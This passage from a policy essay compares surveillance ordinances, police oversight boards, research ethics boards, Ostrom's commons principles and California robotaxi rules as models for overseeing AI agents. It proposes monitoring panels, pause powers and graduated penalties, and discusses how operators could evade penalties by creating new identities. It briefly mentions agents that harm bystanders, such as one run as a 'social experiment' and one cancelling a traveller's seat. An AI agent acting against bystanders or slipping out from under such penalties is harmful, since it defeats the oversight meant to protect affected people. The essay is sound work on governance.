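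Vacancies are one of several ordinary problems that weaken the commission. In 2021 a lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of withholding documents the commission had requested. Pandey and Saxena add that its volunteers had no full-time staff to chase city departments for information. Reports can also be late. The Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission (2026) packet for its February meeting included a report on gunshot detectors for 2024, although such reports are due each spring. The reports for 2025 were on the agenda by April, so the delay was not permanent. But when the commission learns of a problem more than a year after it happened, it can do little for the people affected.

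Pandey and Saxena argue that the deeper cause of these failures is that governments record public input that fits their forms, such as attendance and suggested changes, and filter out demands not to use a system at all. They read 22 documents from Oakland, Detroit and Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which uses software to score families for the risk of child maltreatment. The county's account of its community engagement gives the number of meetings it held but not what people said there. Oakland does better because its council cannot lawfully act until the commission has had a chance to speak. Three places chosen for their differences cannot show how common the pattern is, and Oakland's commission did record a clear no, although the council was free to overrule it.

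### Seattle and San Diego

Seattle requires an impact report and a council vote for each surveillance technology, and a Community Surveillance Working Group assesses the effects on privacy and civil liberties. In 2024 the police proposed street cameras and software for a Real Time Crime Center, which gathers live information for officers. The council approved both, although the working group did not support even a trial. The Urbanist reports that the city's civil rights office had also warned that parts of the plan could worsen racial disparities and that research did not show such systems to be effective against gun violence.

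The trial began in April 2025 with 62 cameras. The police were to evaluate it at the end of 2025 and 2026. West Seattle Blog's *City Council votes to expand surveillance-camera network for SPD's Real-Time Crime Center* (2025) quotes a promise to end it if the data suggested it was ineffective. But the council voted 7–2 to expand it in September 2025, before the first evaluation was due and after dozens of residents had testified against it. The City of Seattle classed the change as a "material update", which does not need a new assessment by the working group. A city can therefore get approval for a small system and enlarge it later with less scrutiny.

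The council did add one safeguard, a possible 60-day pause if there was evidence that someone had accessed the data for civil immigration enforcement. After a new mayor, Katie Wilson, announced her decision on the trial in March 2026, the chair of the council's public safety committee, Bob Kettle, criticized what he called an unjustified pause. Seattle City Council's *Councilmember Kettle criticizes CCTV camera 'pause' as unjustified* (2026) credits the crime centre with helping to solve at least 561 violent crimes in its first eleven months. That is a serious argument for the cameras, but it is unclear from the figure how many of those crimes the police would have solved without them. PubliCola reports that an audit has since recommended limits, including requiring investigators to get a warrant before searching footage.

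In 2022, before San Diego's law took effect, the council voted 5–4 to exempt officers working on federal task forces and to limit the legal fees a successful plaintiff could recover. The San Diego Reader reported that the limit was $15,000 and that the exemption was meant to preserve long-running investigations. Brian Hofer, who later sued Oakland as a former chair of its privacy commission, thought the exemption was narrow enough to accept.

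The larger problem was the number of technologies to review. City departments identified about 300 already in use, and the law gave them one year to get every one approved. By July 2023, none had completed the process. The council unanimously extended the deadline to September 2026. StateScoop calculated that meeting it would require seven or eight reviews a month. By early 2024, the city had finished one review, which covered a network of cameras and licence plate readers and took eight months.

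The council then exempted several categories, including police databases, security cameras on city buildings and "city operational business applications". KPBS (2024) reports that a mayoral adviser told the council the changes would give staff clear direction and let necessary operations continue. The city had a point, because reviewing routine office software the same way as a network of street cameras wastes time. But some advocates told The San Diego Union-Tribune (2024) that the delays had more to do with the city's failure to produce a definitive list of its technologies and to fill a long-vacant seat on the privacy board.

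By July 2026, two months before the deadline, the board's list of remaining technologies had fallen to 24. The exemptions probably explain part of that drop, so it is a poor measure of how much the board has reviewed.

The board has also tried to improve policies without blocking them. In November 2025 it recommended that the council approve a revised policy on licence plate readers only if the police made further changes. According to Tamrat, the police say the readers have helped in more than 600 investigations and 420 arrests. The readers have also contributed to at least one wrongful arrest. Opposition continued after the city's review, and in September 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued to remove the cameras altogether. Daylight San Diego's *ACLU and PANA sue to end Flock surveillance in San Diego* (2026) reports that the case relies on the state constitution, and that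 the mayor's office and the police declined to comment on it.

### How often do cities refuse?

Outright refusals seem to be rare. The City of Seattle's *Adopted Surveillance Impact Report Register* lists technologies in five groups, and the council approved all five. Fidler's comparison of 14 places describes approvals, revisions and reports, but no refusals. It found active oversight in seven places and none in four, while two laws were too new to judge and one city's records were unclear. The four places without active oversight were mostly small and may not have bought anything that needed a review.

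Reviews may influence the police even when the approval rate is high. Police may drop a plan they expect to be rejected, or improve it before the vote, and neither would show up as a refusal. Fidler found that three of the places had made the police revise their policies. DeVries describes how Oakland's commission met the vendor of a parking system and won better protection for drivers' personal information. DeGroff and Cahn (2021), in *New CCOPS on the Beat*, concluded that early compliance seemed to be giving the public more insight and cities more control.

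The ordinances have therefore been better at exposing and modifying surveillance than at preventing it. But even modified rules need to be enforced. San Francisco tightened its rules on Flock data in October 2026 after similar laws had failed to prevent questionable searches. A critic quoted in *SF Tightens Flock Camera Rules; Advocate Says It's 'Performative'* (Sturm, 2026) doubted that the new rules would do more to prevent such searches.

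### Who watches the police themselves?

Civilian oversight of police officers is older and more varied. The United States has close to 200 oversight bodies, and it is hard to tell their powers from their names. Some boards only review investigations the police have completed. These boards are cheap because volunteers can run them, but they depend on the police for information. Others employ their own investigators, which costs much more. Auditors look for patterns across many cases and recommend reforms. Only about 6% of oversight bodies can impose discipline, and for 45%, no law explicitly requires police employees to cooperate with them.

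Cleveland's Community Police Commission is one of the few oversight bodies that can make binding decisions. It began under a 2015 agreement with the federal government, which had found a pattern of excessive force, and in 2021 voters wrote it into the city's charter. It has the final say on police policy, training and discipline, so it can overturn a punishment it considers too light. The mayor and council nominate its 13 members, who must reflect the city's population and can get records without filing a public request. The charter also ties the commission's budget to inflation or to the size of the police budget, which makes it harder for a hostile council to underfund it.

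The police union resisted the 2015 agreement from the start. Its president said that anonymous civilian complaints would violate the officers' contract and could put officers in danger. When the commission voted in December 2023 to stop the police from issuing policies without its approval, Mayor Justin Bibb called the plan dangerous. The city can fairly argue that if a policy leaves officers unable to respond to an emergency, voters will blame the mayor, and they cannot vote out the commissioners. The counterargument is that voters gave the commission this authority because they did not trust the mayor and the police to use it alone.

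Chicago instead divides the work among several bodies.

| Body | Who chooses its members | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| 22 district councils | Local voters elect three members each | Hold monthly meetings and nominate candidates for the community commission |
| Community commission | The mayor picks seven from the councils' nominees | Approve police policy, subject to the mayor's veto, and draw up shortlists for police chief |
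| Civilian Office of Police Accountability | The mayor picks its head from the commission's shortlist | Investigate misconduct and recommend discipline |
| Police Board | The mayor appoints nine members | Decide the most serious disciplinary cases |
| Deputy inspector general | The inspector general nominates and the council confirms | Audit police practices |

This arrangement came out of a long dispute over who should have final authority. One coalition wanted an elected council that could hire and fire the police chief, but by 2020 only 19 of the 26 aldermen it needed supported the plan. Mayor Lori Lightfoot abandoned a milder proposal in a dispute over whether she or the civilians would control policy. Under the 2021 compromise, the mayor can veto the commission's policy decisions, and two-thirds of the city council can override the veto.

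Chicago's system limits the damage that one captured or incompetent body can do, and its district councils give residents a direct vote. But someone with a complaint may struggle to work out which body to approach, and the body that investigates cannot punish anyone. Cleveland's commission is easier to understand and more powerful, but more depends on how good its 13 members are.

### Do stronger boards change how police behave?

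A board's effects are much harder to establish than its formal powers. Complaints are a poor measure, because a board that people trust may receive more of them even as officers behave better. Serious incidents are more reliable but too rare to show much in a single city. Suppose a city averages ten police shootings a year and a new board reduces the average to eight. If shootings vary randomly around those averages, the city would need 18 years of records before the change and 18 after for the expected fall to be twice its standard error.

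Pooling a dozen such cities would cut that to a year and a half on each side. But 6% of 200 bodies is only about a dozen, and cities that create strong boards often do so after a scandal, when conduct may be at its worst and likely to improve anyway. They may also make other changes at the same time. Cleveland's commission arrived along with federal demands for a new approach to policing, so a fall in the use of force could be due to either.

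A convincing study would compare similar departments over many years, including some whose boards gained or lost power for reasons unrelated to police conduct. Without such a study, the case for giving a board decision-making power rests mainly on fairness to people with complaints. That is a good reason to have such a board, but it does not show that the board prevents harm.

### What carries over to AI agents

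The closest match to surveillance technology is an agent that a city buys. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) suggests surveillance ordinances as a model for public review of government algorithms. A council could require an impact report and a use policy before it lets an agent schedule home carers' visits. The policy would set out which visits the agent may change and when a person has to approve. Anyone harmed could sue to enforce the policy, even without a contract with the vendor.

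The existing ordinances often would not cover an agent that cancels a visit, because they define technology by its ability to watch people. Such an agent does harm through its actions and may not need a camera or microphone. San Diego's exemption for business software could also apply to many of the agents a city is likely to buy. A better definition would be based on what the software can do to somebody without an employee's approval.

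Approval would also have to cover later changes. Police in Mountain View, California, discovered in early 2026 that Flock had, without notice, switched on features that opened the city's plate records to other agencies. According to a document in a City of Berkeley (2026) meeting packet, more than 250 California agencies had made about 600,000 unauthorised searches over more than a year. The police chief shut off all 30 cameras, and the council unanimously ended the contract three weeks later. Vendors can also update an agent without notice, and an annual report would reveal the change far too late. The contract should therefore require notice of every change in the agent's model, tools or access, and the city should be able to suspend the agent while it checks the change.

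The review also needs paid staff and a sensible rule for what happens to an agent while its review is unfinished. The city has little reason to hurry if the agent may keep running until the review ends, but if the agent must stop at a deadline, residents could lose a useful service because a volunteer board has too few members. A fair compromise would be to let low-risk agents continue for a fixed period but suspend those that can cause serious harm.

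This kind of oversight does not cover agents that the city has not bought. Oakland's council can order its police to stop using a camera because the police work for the city. It has no such authority over the owner of MJ Rathbun or an airline whose agent cancels a resident's seat. The oversight can cover some private systems when a public body wants their data. For example, the unsigned Flock contract included a platform through which residents and businesses could connect their own cameras, and Oakland's ordinance requires approval for agreements of that kind. Otherwise, a city would have to regulate private operators directly, which it can do only where state law allows it.

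## What do research ethics boards and shared resources teach?

Medical researchers need permission from an ethics board before they experiment on people, and many farming and fishing communities have managed water, forests and fish for generations without a government or an owner in charge. Both systems have had to restrain people who gain from an activity while others bear much of the risk. An AI agent that serves its operator at a bystander's expense poses the same problem.

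### Permission to experiment on people

In the United States, a research ethics board is called an institutional review board. It reads the plan for a study and can approve it, demand changes or reject it. The main American rules, known as the Common Rule, date from 1991 and cover research that federal agencies support. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026), researchers must normally get informed consent, which includes telling people about the study's purpose, procedures, risks and benefits. A board can waive consent only if the risk is minimal, the waiver does not harm people's rights or welfare, and the study could not practicably be done without the waiver.

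The Code of Federal Regulations' *IRB membership* (2020) requires a research ethics board to have at least five members with varying backgrounds. At least one must be concerned mainly with science and at least one with nonscientific areas. At least one must have no connection to the institution, personally or through immediate family. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions but cannot otherwise take part in the review. The institution must also give the board a place to meet and enough staff, support that Oakland's privacy commission lacked.

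Klitzman's *Institutional Review Board Community Members* describes a ruling that one person can be both the nonscientist and the outsider on a board. A lawful board can therefore consist of four hospital employees and one outsider. It doesn't need a member from the group under study. A board that regularly reviews research on vulnerable people only has to consider including someone experienced in working with them, although research on prisoners requires a representative.

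These rules protect very few of the people whom agents affect. The operator of MJ Rathbun called the project a social experiment, but a private individual without federal money doesn't need a board's approval to run one. The protections may also shrink, as Blizovsky (2026) reports on the Hebrew-language science site Hayadan that the US health department plans to exempt more low-risk studies from review. The department has not published the wording, so it is not yet clear which studies would qualify.

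### What the outside members do

Lidz, Simon and colleagues observed 17 board meetings at large American medical centres for *The participation of community members on medical institutional review boards* (2012). Community members rarely led the review of a study and were hesitant about doing so. When a study was not assigned to them, they played a much larger part than other members, mostly by discussing what the consent form told people. They seemed to provide a nonscientist's view more than to represent a community.

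*The Silent Majority* (Candilis, Lidz and colleagues, 2012) found that chairs and lead reviewers contributed most on the boards of eight leading centres, and that other members, not only lay ones, added little. Lay members have particular reasons to keep quiet. Klitzman cites a survey of 32 of them in which 88% had occasionally felt intimidated and disrespected by the scientists, even though most held advanced degrees. By contrast, *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* reports that nonscientists on the boards of the National Institutes of Health felt that others listened to them. Both surveys were small, and members who feel heard may still not influence decisions.

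Where lay members have influence, it is mostly over the consent form. One chair told Klitzman that his board postpones a study if the form isn't clear, and gives community members' opinions extra weight in that decision. Their opinions are useful because a doctor may not notice which words a patient won't understand. But a clear form can still describe an unreasonable risk. *A blank check or a global public good* quotes a community representative in Colombia who said "I only read the consents" and doesn't review the rest of the plan.

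Boards often find these members by word of mouth. Klitzman's interviewees mentioned retired lawyers, a former research director and a former board administrator. One chair was pleased that clergy on his board had praised studies in church and helped recruit participants. Klitzman points out that this could create a conflict of interest. Only one of the 46 people he interviewed was a nonscientific member, so his study mostly shows how boards see their outsiders.

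*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership* (Tumilty, Young and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies from around the world and found little evidence about which mix of members makes a board most effective. One of those studies suggests that how a board defines the job matters. Nonscientists on ethics boards saw themselves as lacking expertise, while members of community advisory boards saw themselves as experts on their own communities. A board overseeing an AI agent should therefore probably include someone for their experience of depending on the agent's work, and give them a question to answer that the engineers can't.

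### A drug trial in Phnom Penh

A community advisory board is a group of local people who advise researchers on a trial but normally cannot block it. It is separate from the ethics board. In Uganda, the boards for heart disease trials include local leaders and people with the disease. *Community-informed trial design and implementation to optimize recruitment and retention* reports that their advice led to more radio publicity, better messages to parents and demonstrations for caregivers. These changes helped families, but also helped researchers find and keep participants. Boards face a harder test when people object to the terms of the trial itself.

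In 2004, American and Australian researchers planned to test whether tenofovir, a drug that treats HIV, could also prevent infection. They wanted 960 uninfected sex workers in Phnom Penh to take either the drug or a placebo every day for a year. *The Trials of Tenofovir* (Hammer and Lundstrom, 2005) explains why the researchers chose this group. HIV is transmitted in only about one in 1,000 acts of vaginal sex, so a trial needs very many people, a long time, or participants at unusually high risk. People at high risk are often poor and easy to exploit.

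The Women's Network for Unity, a sex workers' union with about 5,000 members, objected. It wanted insurance against the drug's side effects for at least 30 years, and access to the drug afterwards if it worked. It also feared that women would stop using condoms because they felt protected, even though some would be taking a placebo. Under international guidelines, researchers were already supposed to provide free treatment for trial injuries. But an official at the Cambodian centre responsible for the study told The Phnom Penh Post that the centre could guarantee free care only during the year of the trial.

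Hammer and Lundstrom compare the insurance demand, which newspapers often portrayed as unreasonable, to asking for a warranty, which a seller can offer cheaply if the product is as safe as the seller says. Suppose the researchers had expected one woman in 1,000 to need care costing $20,000. A guarantee for all 960 women would have cost about $19,200 on average, and offering it would have shown that the researchers believed their own estimate. The union overlooked some reassuring evidence, since many people with HIV had already taken tenofovir, but the researchers had given the union little reason to trust them.

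In July, activists and sex workers' representatives protested at an international AIDS conference in Bangkok. *Media reporting of tenofovir trials in Cambodia and Cameroon* describes how the Cambodian prime minister, Hun Sen, then stopped the trial before anyone had enrolled. His health ministry gave no official reason. PATH's *Preventing Prevention Trial Failures*, a case study based on extensive interviews, found that accounts of the dispute often conflicted, and it does not present any of them as the real story. The union's campaign clearly mattered, but only the government could stop the trial.

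Lange (2005), in *We Must Not Let Protestors Derail Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV*, argued that a few activist groups were holding the AIDS community hostage. Women often cannot make men use condoms, so they badly needed a method they could control themselves. Later trials showed that pills containing tenofovir prevent HIV when people take them regularly, so the delay did harm. But most of the union's demands were reasonable, and it had no formal way to bargain for them. An advisory board with the power to negotiate over injury care might have saved the trial.

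*The Abandoned Trials of Pre-Exposure Prophylaxis for HIV* (Singh and Mills, 2005) recommended putting activist groups on community advisory boards and appointing liaison officers to spot disputes early. In 2007, the United Nations AIDS programme and an advocacy group published guidelines on involving communities in HIV prevention trials.

The women in Phnom Penh also had a power that bystanders usually lack, because a trial cannot run if nobody will take part. An airline's AI agent, by contrast, can cancel a man's seat without his cooperation.

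### Stopping a trial from the inside

Neither the women nor the researchers in Phnom Penh would have known who was taking tenofovir. This keeps people's hopes from affecting the results, but it also makes it hard for researchers to notice that a drug is hurting people. Many trials therefore have a data monitoring board, a small group of outside experts who can see the results for each treatment while the trial is running. They can recommend stopping early if the drug is harmful, if it clearly works, or if the trial can no longer answer its question. The sponsor usually makes the final decision.

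Checking more often isn't always better, because each extra check adds a chance of a false alarm. If a board tests for a difference once at the common 5% threshold, it has a 5% chance of finding one that isn't there. If it tests at five evenly spaced points, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%. Before they see any results, boards therefore agree on stricter thresholds for early checks.

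Two other tenofovir trials show why access to records matters. Cameroon's government halted one in February 2005, with about 400 people enrolled, after activists complained that it had only five counsellors. According to Singh and Mills, an official inquiry found that rumours of researchers injecting participants with HIV were false, but it asked for more regular reports and formal accreditation of a clinic. In March 2005, the same research organisation closed its Nigerian trial, which more than 100 people had joined, because the site could not meet the required laboratory and operating standards. It made that decision in consultation with its independent monitoring committee, which could work from the trial's own data, while the protests in Cameroon mixed real problems with false ones.

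### Sharing water, forests and fish

Economists call a fishery a common-pool resource because it is hard to keep people out and each fish that one boat catches is unavailable to the others. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the American political scientist Elinor Ostrom challenged what many scholars had assumed until the 1980s, that users would ruin such resources unless a government or private owner took over. She found that communities' long-lasting arrangements tended to share eight features, which she called design principles, although their particular rules differed.

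Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the principles on 77 cases from later research and split three of the principles into two parts each. They counted a case as fitting a principle if the community followed it and managed the resource successfully, or didn't follow it and failed.

| Ostrom's principle | Cases that fit | Cases that don't |
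|---|---|---|
| 1. It is clear who may use the resource | 53 | 10 |
| It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 29 | 13 |
| 2. Rules on use suit local conditions | 25 | 5 |
| People's benefits are in proportion to what they put in | 20 | 2 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 36 | 13 |
| 4. Somebody checks on the users and the resource | 50 | 13 |
| Those who check are users or answer to them | 35 | 3 |
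| 5. Penalties rise with seriousness or repetition | 25 | 11 |
| 6. There is a quick, cheap way to settle disputes | 32 | 10 |
| 7. The government lets users make their own rules | 35 | 16 |
| 8. Small bodies are nested in larger ones | 34 | 17 |

The best-supported principle is that monitors should answer to the users. Of 28 communities with such monitors, 27 succeeded, compared with two of the ten without them. Cox and colleagues describe two forests in Nepal. In Jylachitti, the users hired two guards, paid them through contributions from each household and supervised their work. In Dhulikhel, local authorities paid the guards and the users did not supervise them, and people began to take too much timber. But Dhulikhel had also banned villagers from collecting even the fallen twigs and leaves they had always gathered, so who employed the guards may not fully explain the overuse.

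Graduated penalties start low because a first offence may be a mistake, and a harsh response could drive a useful member away. The penalties rise for repeat offenders. Of 20 communities with such penalties, 13 succeeded, compared with four of 16 without. In Maharashtra, India, three communities had rising penalties for misusing their forests, but only the successful one enforced them strictly. Communities can also keep order in other ways. In one Zimbabwean district, people preferred to spend time reaching agreement, and the village that seemed to manage its water best also had a lively social life.

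Nesting matters when one group's use affects another's. Farmers on one branch of a canal may get no water, however well they share it, because farmers upstream took it. Many traditional irrigation systems therefore have an organisation for each branch and a larger one for the whole canal. The communities that run New Mexico's old irrigation ditches took disputes with one another to outside courts, and some agreements more than a century old still govern how they share water. The evidence for nesting is the weakest in the table. Of 40 nested systems, 27 succeeded, compared with four of the other 11, and the association narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

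### How well do the principles hold up?

Cox and colleagues also scored 91 studies from 1 (highly unsupportive of the principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Nine theoretical papers averaged only 2.33, so most of the opposition came from theoretical arguments rather than fieldwork.

The case counts probably make the principles look stronger than they are. Cox and colleagues left a principle blank when a case did not clearly mention it, so fewer than half of the cases count towards the result on graduated penalties. Researchers may be more likely to mention good monitors when explaining a success than when explaining a failure. Cause and effect can also run the other way. Among 95 Indian forests, those with a guard tended to be in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when their forests were already in trouble.

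Critics say the list of principles is incomplete, and Cox and colleagues agree. It barely covers trust, or outside markets, which can make people less dependent on the shared resource and so less willing to cooperate. Critics also doubt that principles from small communities apply to very large systems, which the review did not test. Others think the approach treats communities as more united than they are, and fear that officials will apply the principles the same way everywhere. Cox and colleagues reply that the principles can be combined with a diagnosis of each case, and that the principles make success more likely but don't guarantee it.

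*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies the principles to AI. Monitoring would then mean checking where training data came from, how a model behaves, and how much computing power and energy it uses. The comparison is harder to make for agents because they act on other people's resources.

### An agent that looks after a software library

Suppose thousands of programs rely on a free library that converts dates and times. Its two volunteer maintainers are exhausted, and a company offers an agent that will fix bugs and prepare new versions. A mistake in the library could shift every appointment at a clinic by an hour. Any number of programs can share the code without depleting it, but the people who check changes have limited time, and an agent can propose more changes in an afternoon than they can read in a month.

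A panel of seven could decide whether to admit the agent: the two maintainers, four people chosen by lottery from projects that depend on the library, and one outsider with no connection to the library or the company. Unlike research ethics boards, this panel would give a majority to the people who bear the risk. The company could answer questions but not vote. The agent would first go through a trial period like the one Wikipedia requires for bots. The panel's approval would then name the company as operator, list the changes the agent may make alone, and lapse if the company switched to another model.

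Following the example of Jylachitti, the panel could hire two reviewers to watch the agent, with money from businesses that use the library. The company could contribute money but would have no say in whom the panel hired. The reviewers could pause the agent immediately. They would see its instructions and full logs in confidence, as a data monitoring board sees results that others can't.

They would also need a rule for ordinary mistakes. Suppose the agent makes 100 changes a week and the panel accepts that 2% will need to be undone. If the panel paused the agent after any week with six or more bad changes, an agent that kept to 2% would still reach that limit by chance in about 1.5% of weeks, giving it a 56% chance of at least one needless pause in a year. A limit of eight would cut that chance to about 5%. If the agent's error rate jumped to 10%, the higher limit would still trigger a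 pause in about four weeks out of five.

Penalties for breaking the terms of approval would increase with each offence. If the agent released a new version without the required human approval, the reviewers would withdraw the version and tell the company which rule the agent had broken. For the next month, a person would have to approve every change. After a second offence, the agent could only make suggestions. After a third offence within a year, the panel would end its approval and bar the company and all its agents for a year. The panel would impose this last penalty immediately for code that stole passwords.

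The penalties have to reach the company because an agent may learn nothing from them. *Deliberative Curation* (2026), which proposes a similar scale of penalties for agents that share a knowledge base, notes that some agents keep no memory between tasks. For these agents, a penalty such as a limit on how fast they can work only contains the damage. The paper therefore proposes letting operators look up whether their agents are under a penalty and making them responsible for checking.

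The panel would also need a larger body above it. A barred company could take its agent to another library, but the site that distributes thousands of libraries could enforce the ban across all of them. The site could also hear the company's appeal, since the volunteers who imposed a penalty shouldn't be the only judges of whether it was fair.

### When the offender can change its name

The communities Ostrom studied could usually recognise an offender, so a fisher who lost the right to use a bay couldn't easily return under a new identity. An operator can give an AI agent a new account in minutes, which particularly undermines penalties that rise with each repeat offence.

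Suppose the three penalties cost an operator $100, $1,000 and $10,000, and a new account costs $20. An operator who expects the third penalty can open a new account before the agent offends again and pay only $120. An operator who can do this never needs to pay more per offence than the first penalty plus the price of a new account, however steep the later penalties are. An operator could also run 50 copies under different names, each of which commits one offence and gets a warning.

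The panel could deter operators from switching to new identities by requiring a deposit or a long trial period. If operators lost a $5,000 deposit when they abandoned an account, avoiding the third penalty would cost $5,120. But a student with a useful agent would also have to pay the $5,000 deposit. Checking who the operator is would be fairer, if the panel had a reliable way to do it.

Operators can also leave more easily than farmers can. Cox and colleagues cite an argument that Ostrom's cases succeeded because they were communities of "mutually vulnerable actors", who needed one another's cooperation. A company that can take its agent elsewhere is hardly vulnerable to the users of one library. The panel could prefer an operator whose own products depend on the library, because a bad version of the library would hurt that operator too.

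A barred company could also publish its own copy of the library and have its agent maintain that, which most free software licences allow. The panel could still decide what went into the original, but it could not stop the agent from running unless it controlled something harder to copy, such as a licence to use computing power.

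## Can a town refuse a machine that the state allows?

A driverless taxi has to use public roads, so whoever controls the roads can stop it. In California that is mostly the state, and cities cannot ban the cars themselves. Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the San Diego council unanimously urged state leaders to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars operate.

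### Who gives permission in California

Two state agencies regulate driverless cars. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or run them on public roads. The Public Utilities Commission, which also regulates electricity and railways, decides whether the company may carry passengers and charge them. A robotaxi company therefore needs permits from both. The governor appoints the DMV's director and the five utilities commissioners.

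Cities can object to an application, but they cannot limit the number of cars or keep them away from a school when classes let out. On Arnstein's ladder, this is consultation. In 2024, State Senator Dave Cortese proposed a bill that would have given cities some of these powers, but it died in the Assembly.

A city has more power over property that it owns. San Francisco owns its airport, so Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, needed the city's permission to pick people up there. This let the city set terms that it could not set for its streets. The September 2025 permit required Waymo to start with a specialist behind the wheel, then carry employees, and only then the public.

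Local police also used to have very little power over a car with no driver. In September 2025, officers in San Bruno, south of San Francisco, stopped a Waymo after an illegal U-turn and found no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, has let officers send the manufacturer a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the manufacturer must report to the DMV. Emergency services can also order a company to clear its cars from an area, and the company must direct them to leave within two minutes.

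The notice carries no automatic fine. It is useful because it reports what a local officer saw to the DMV, which can restrict the permit. But the officer has to see the violation, and the DMV decides how to respond.

### San Francisco's objections in 2023

In 2023 Waymo and Cruise, which General Motors controlled, wanted to charge for driverless rides at all hours throughout San Francisco. The city's transport agencies and its fire department asked the utilities commission to wait. Firefighters had recorded more than 50 occasions that year when a driverless car got in their way, for example by blocking an engine or driving into an emergency scene. The companies replied that human drivers were far more dangerous. Some blind residents also wanted the service because human drivers had refused to take their guide dogs.

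Some opponents acted without waiting for the commission. They found that a traffic cone on the bonnet would immobilise a car, so anyone on the street could stop one, including people with no good reason to.

On 10 August the commission approved both companies by three votes to one. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and Cruise halved its fleet at the DMV's request. On 2 October a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, then pulled towards the kerb and dragged her about 20 feet. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had withheld video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but it took its driverless cars off the road nationwide. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business at the end of 2024.

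One lesson is that the fire department knew something important about how the cars behaved, and the commissioners who voted were free to give it little weight. The outcome does not show that the city was right and the commission wrong. The city had mostly complained about emergency scenes, while Cruise's downfall came from a car that failed to recognise that a person was underneath it. The city had also objected to Waymo, whose service survived and grew.

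### The freeway ban of November 2026

Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California in November 2025. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the trouble began the following May, when cars entered construction zones. The DMV restricted the cars, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide. The company also recalled thousands of cars that year after some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Freeway rides gradually returned from late July.

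The corrections did not work. On 5 November three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another, in San Francisco, tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety". It did this by restricting the company's deployment and driverless-testing permits (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026).

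The DMV announced the ban six days after it took effect. Waymo must prove its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes before they return to freeways (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The order applies only to California, but Waymo again paused freeway rides in all its markets (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Passengers in Phoenix and Miami lost the service, and road workers there gained some protection, because a regulator in another state acted. Waymo kept offering rides on ordinary streets and testing on freeways with a specialist at the wheel.

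On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator of vehicle safety. A recall of a driverless car usually means a software update. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November it was still working on a fix and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

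The other recall concerns people directing traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car was obeying an officer until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished the update for this problem on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

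The federal regulator is also investigating whether an update from late 2025 failed to stop Waymos from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Most of the violations came after the update. Austin's school district had noticed the problem because its buses carry cameras that record passing cars. It asked Waymo to stay off the roads while children were getting on and off, but Waymo declined. Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017, so the district had no way to enforce its request despite its good evidence.

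### What the crash figures leave out

Waymo's best argument is its safety record. Sataua reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, and 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund, also found a large benefit in an outside study of about 50 million miles. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles and human drivers had 4.06. This 68% reduction does not contradict the earlier study's 82%, because the two studies count different kinds of crash.

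The benefit also varies by city. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reports that the institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles and 35% fewer in San Francisco. San Francisco's reduction is still substantial, but a regulator who relied on the average would overstate the benefit to the city.

These figures are limited evidence about freeway driving near roadworks. Passengers could take freeway trips for only part of the year before June 2026, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on ordinary streets. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's cars and software change constantly, so its older miles may come from a different product.

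Crash figures also leave out near misses, so they include none of the 11 closed-lane incidents. At half a million rides a week, Waymo would have given about 2.9 million rides in the 40 days those incidents span, or one incident for every 260,000 rides. The rate for freeway rides must be higher, since most rides presumably don't use a freeway. A passenger might reasonably accept that risk, but road workers are exposed to it without having agreed to it.

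Waymo's figures also don't count congestion. *SF Mayor Wants Stricter Rules for Waymo After Traffic Chaos* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that after a traffic jam that lasted for hours, San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, asked the utilities commission for tighter limits on where, when and how many robotaxis operate. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reports that local transport officials in San Diego repeated the call for local control after the freeway ban and an incident at a trolley station. *Robotaxis Mask the Symptom. Our Cities Need the Cure* (Hatlestad, 2026), written on behalf of a local climate group, argues that robotaxis leave a city dependent on cars when it needs better public transport and safer streets. A city could accept this broader objection without disputing Waymo's figures.

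### A ward that said no to delivery robots

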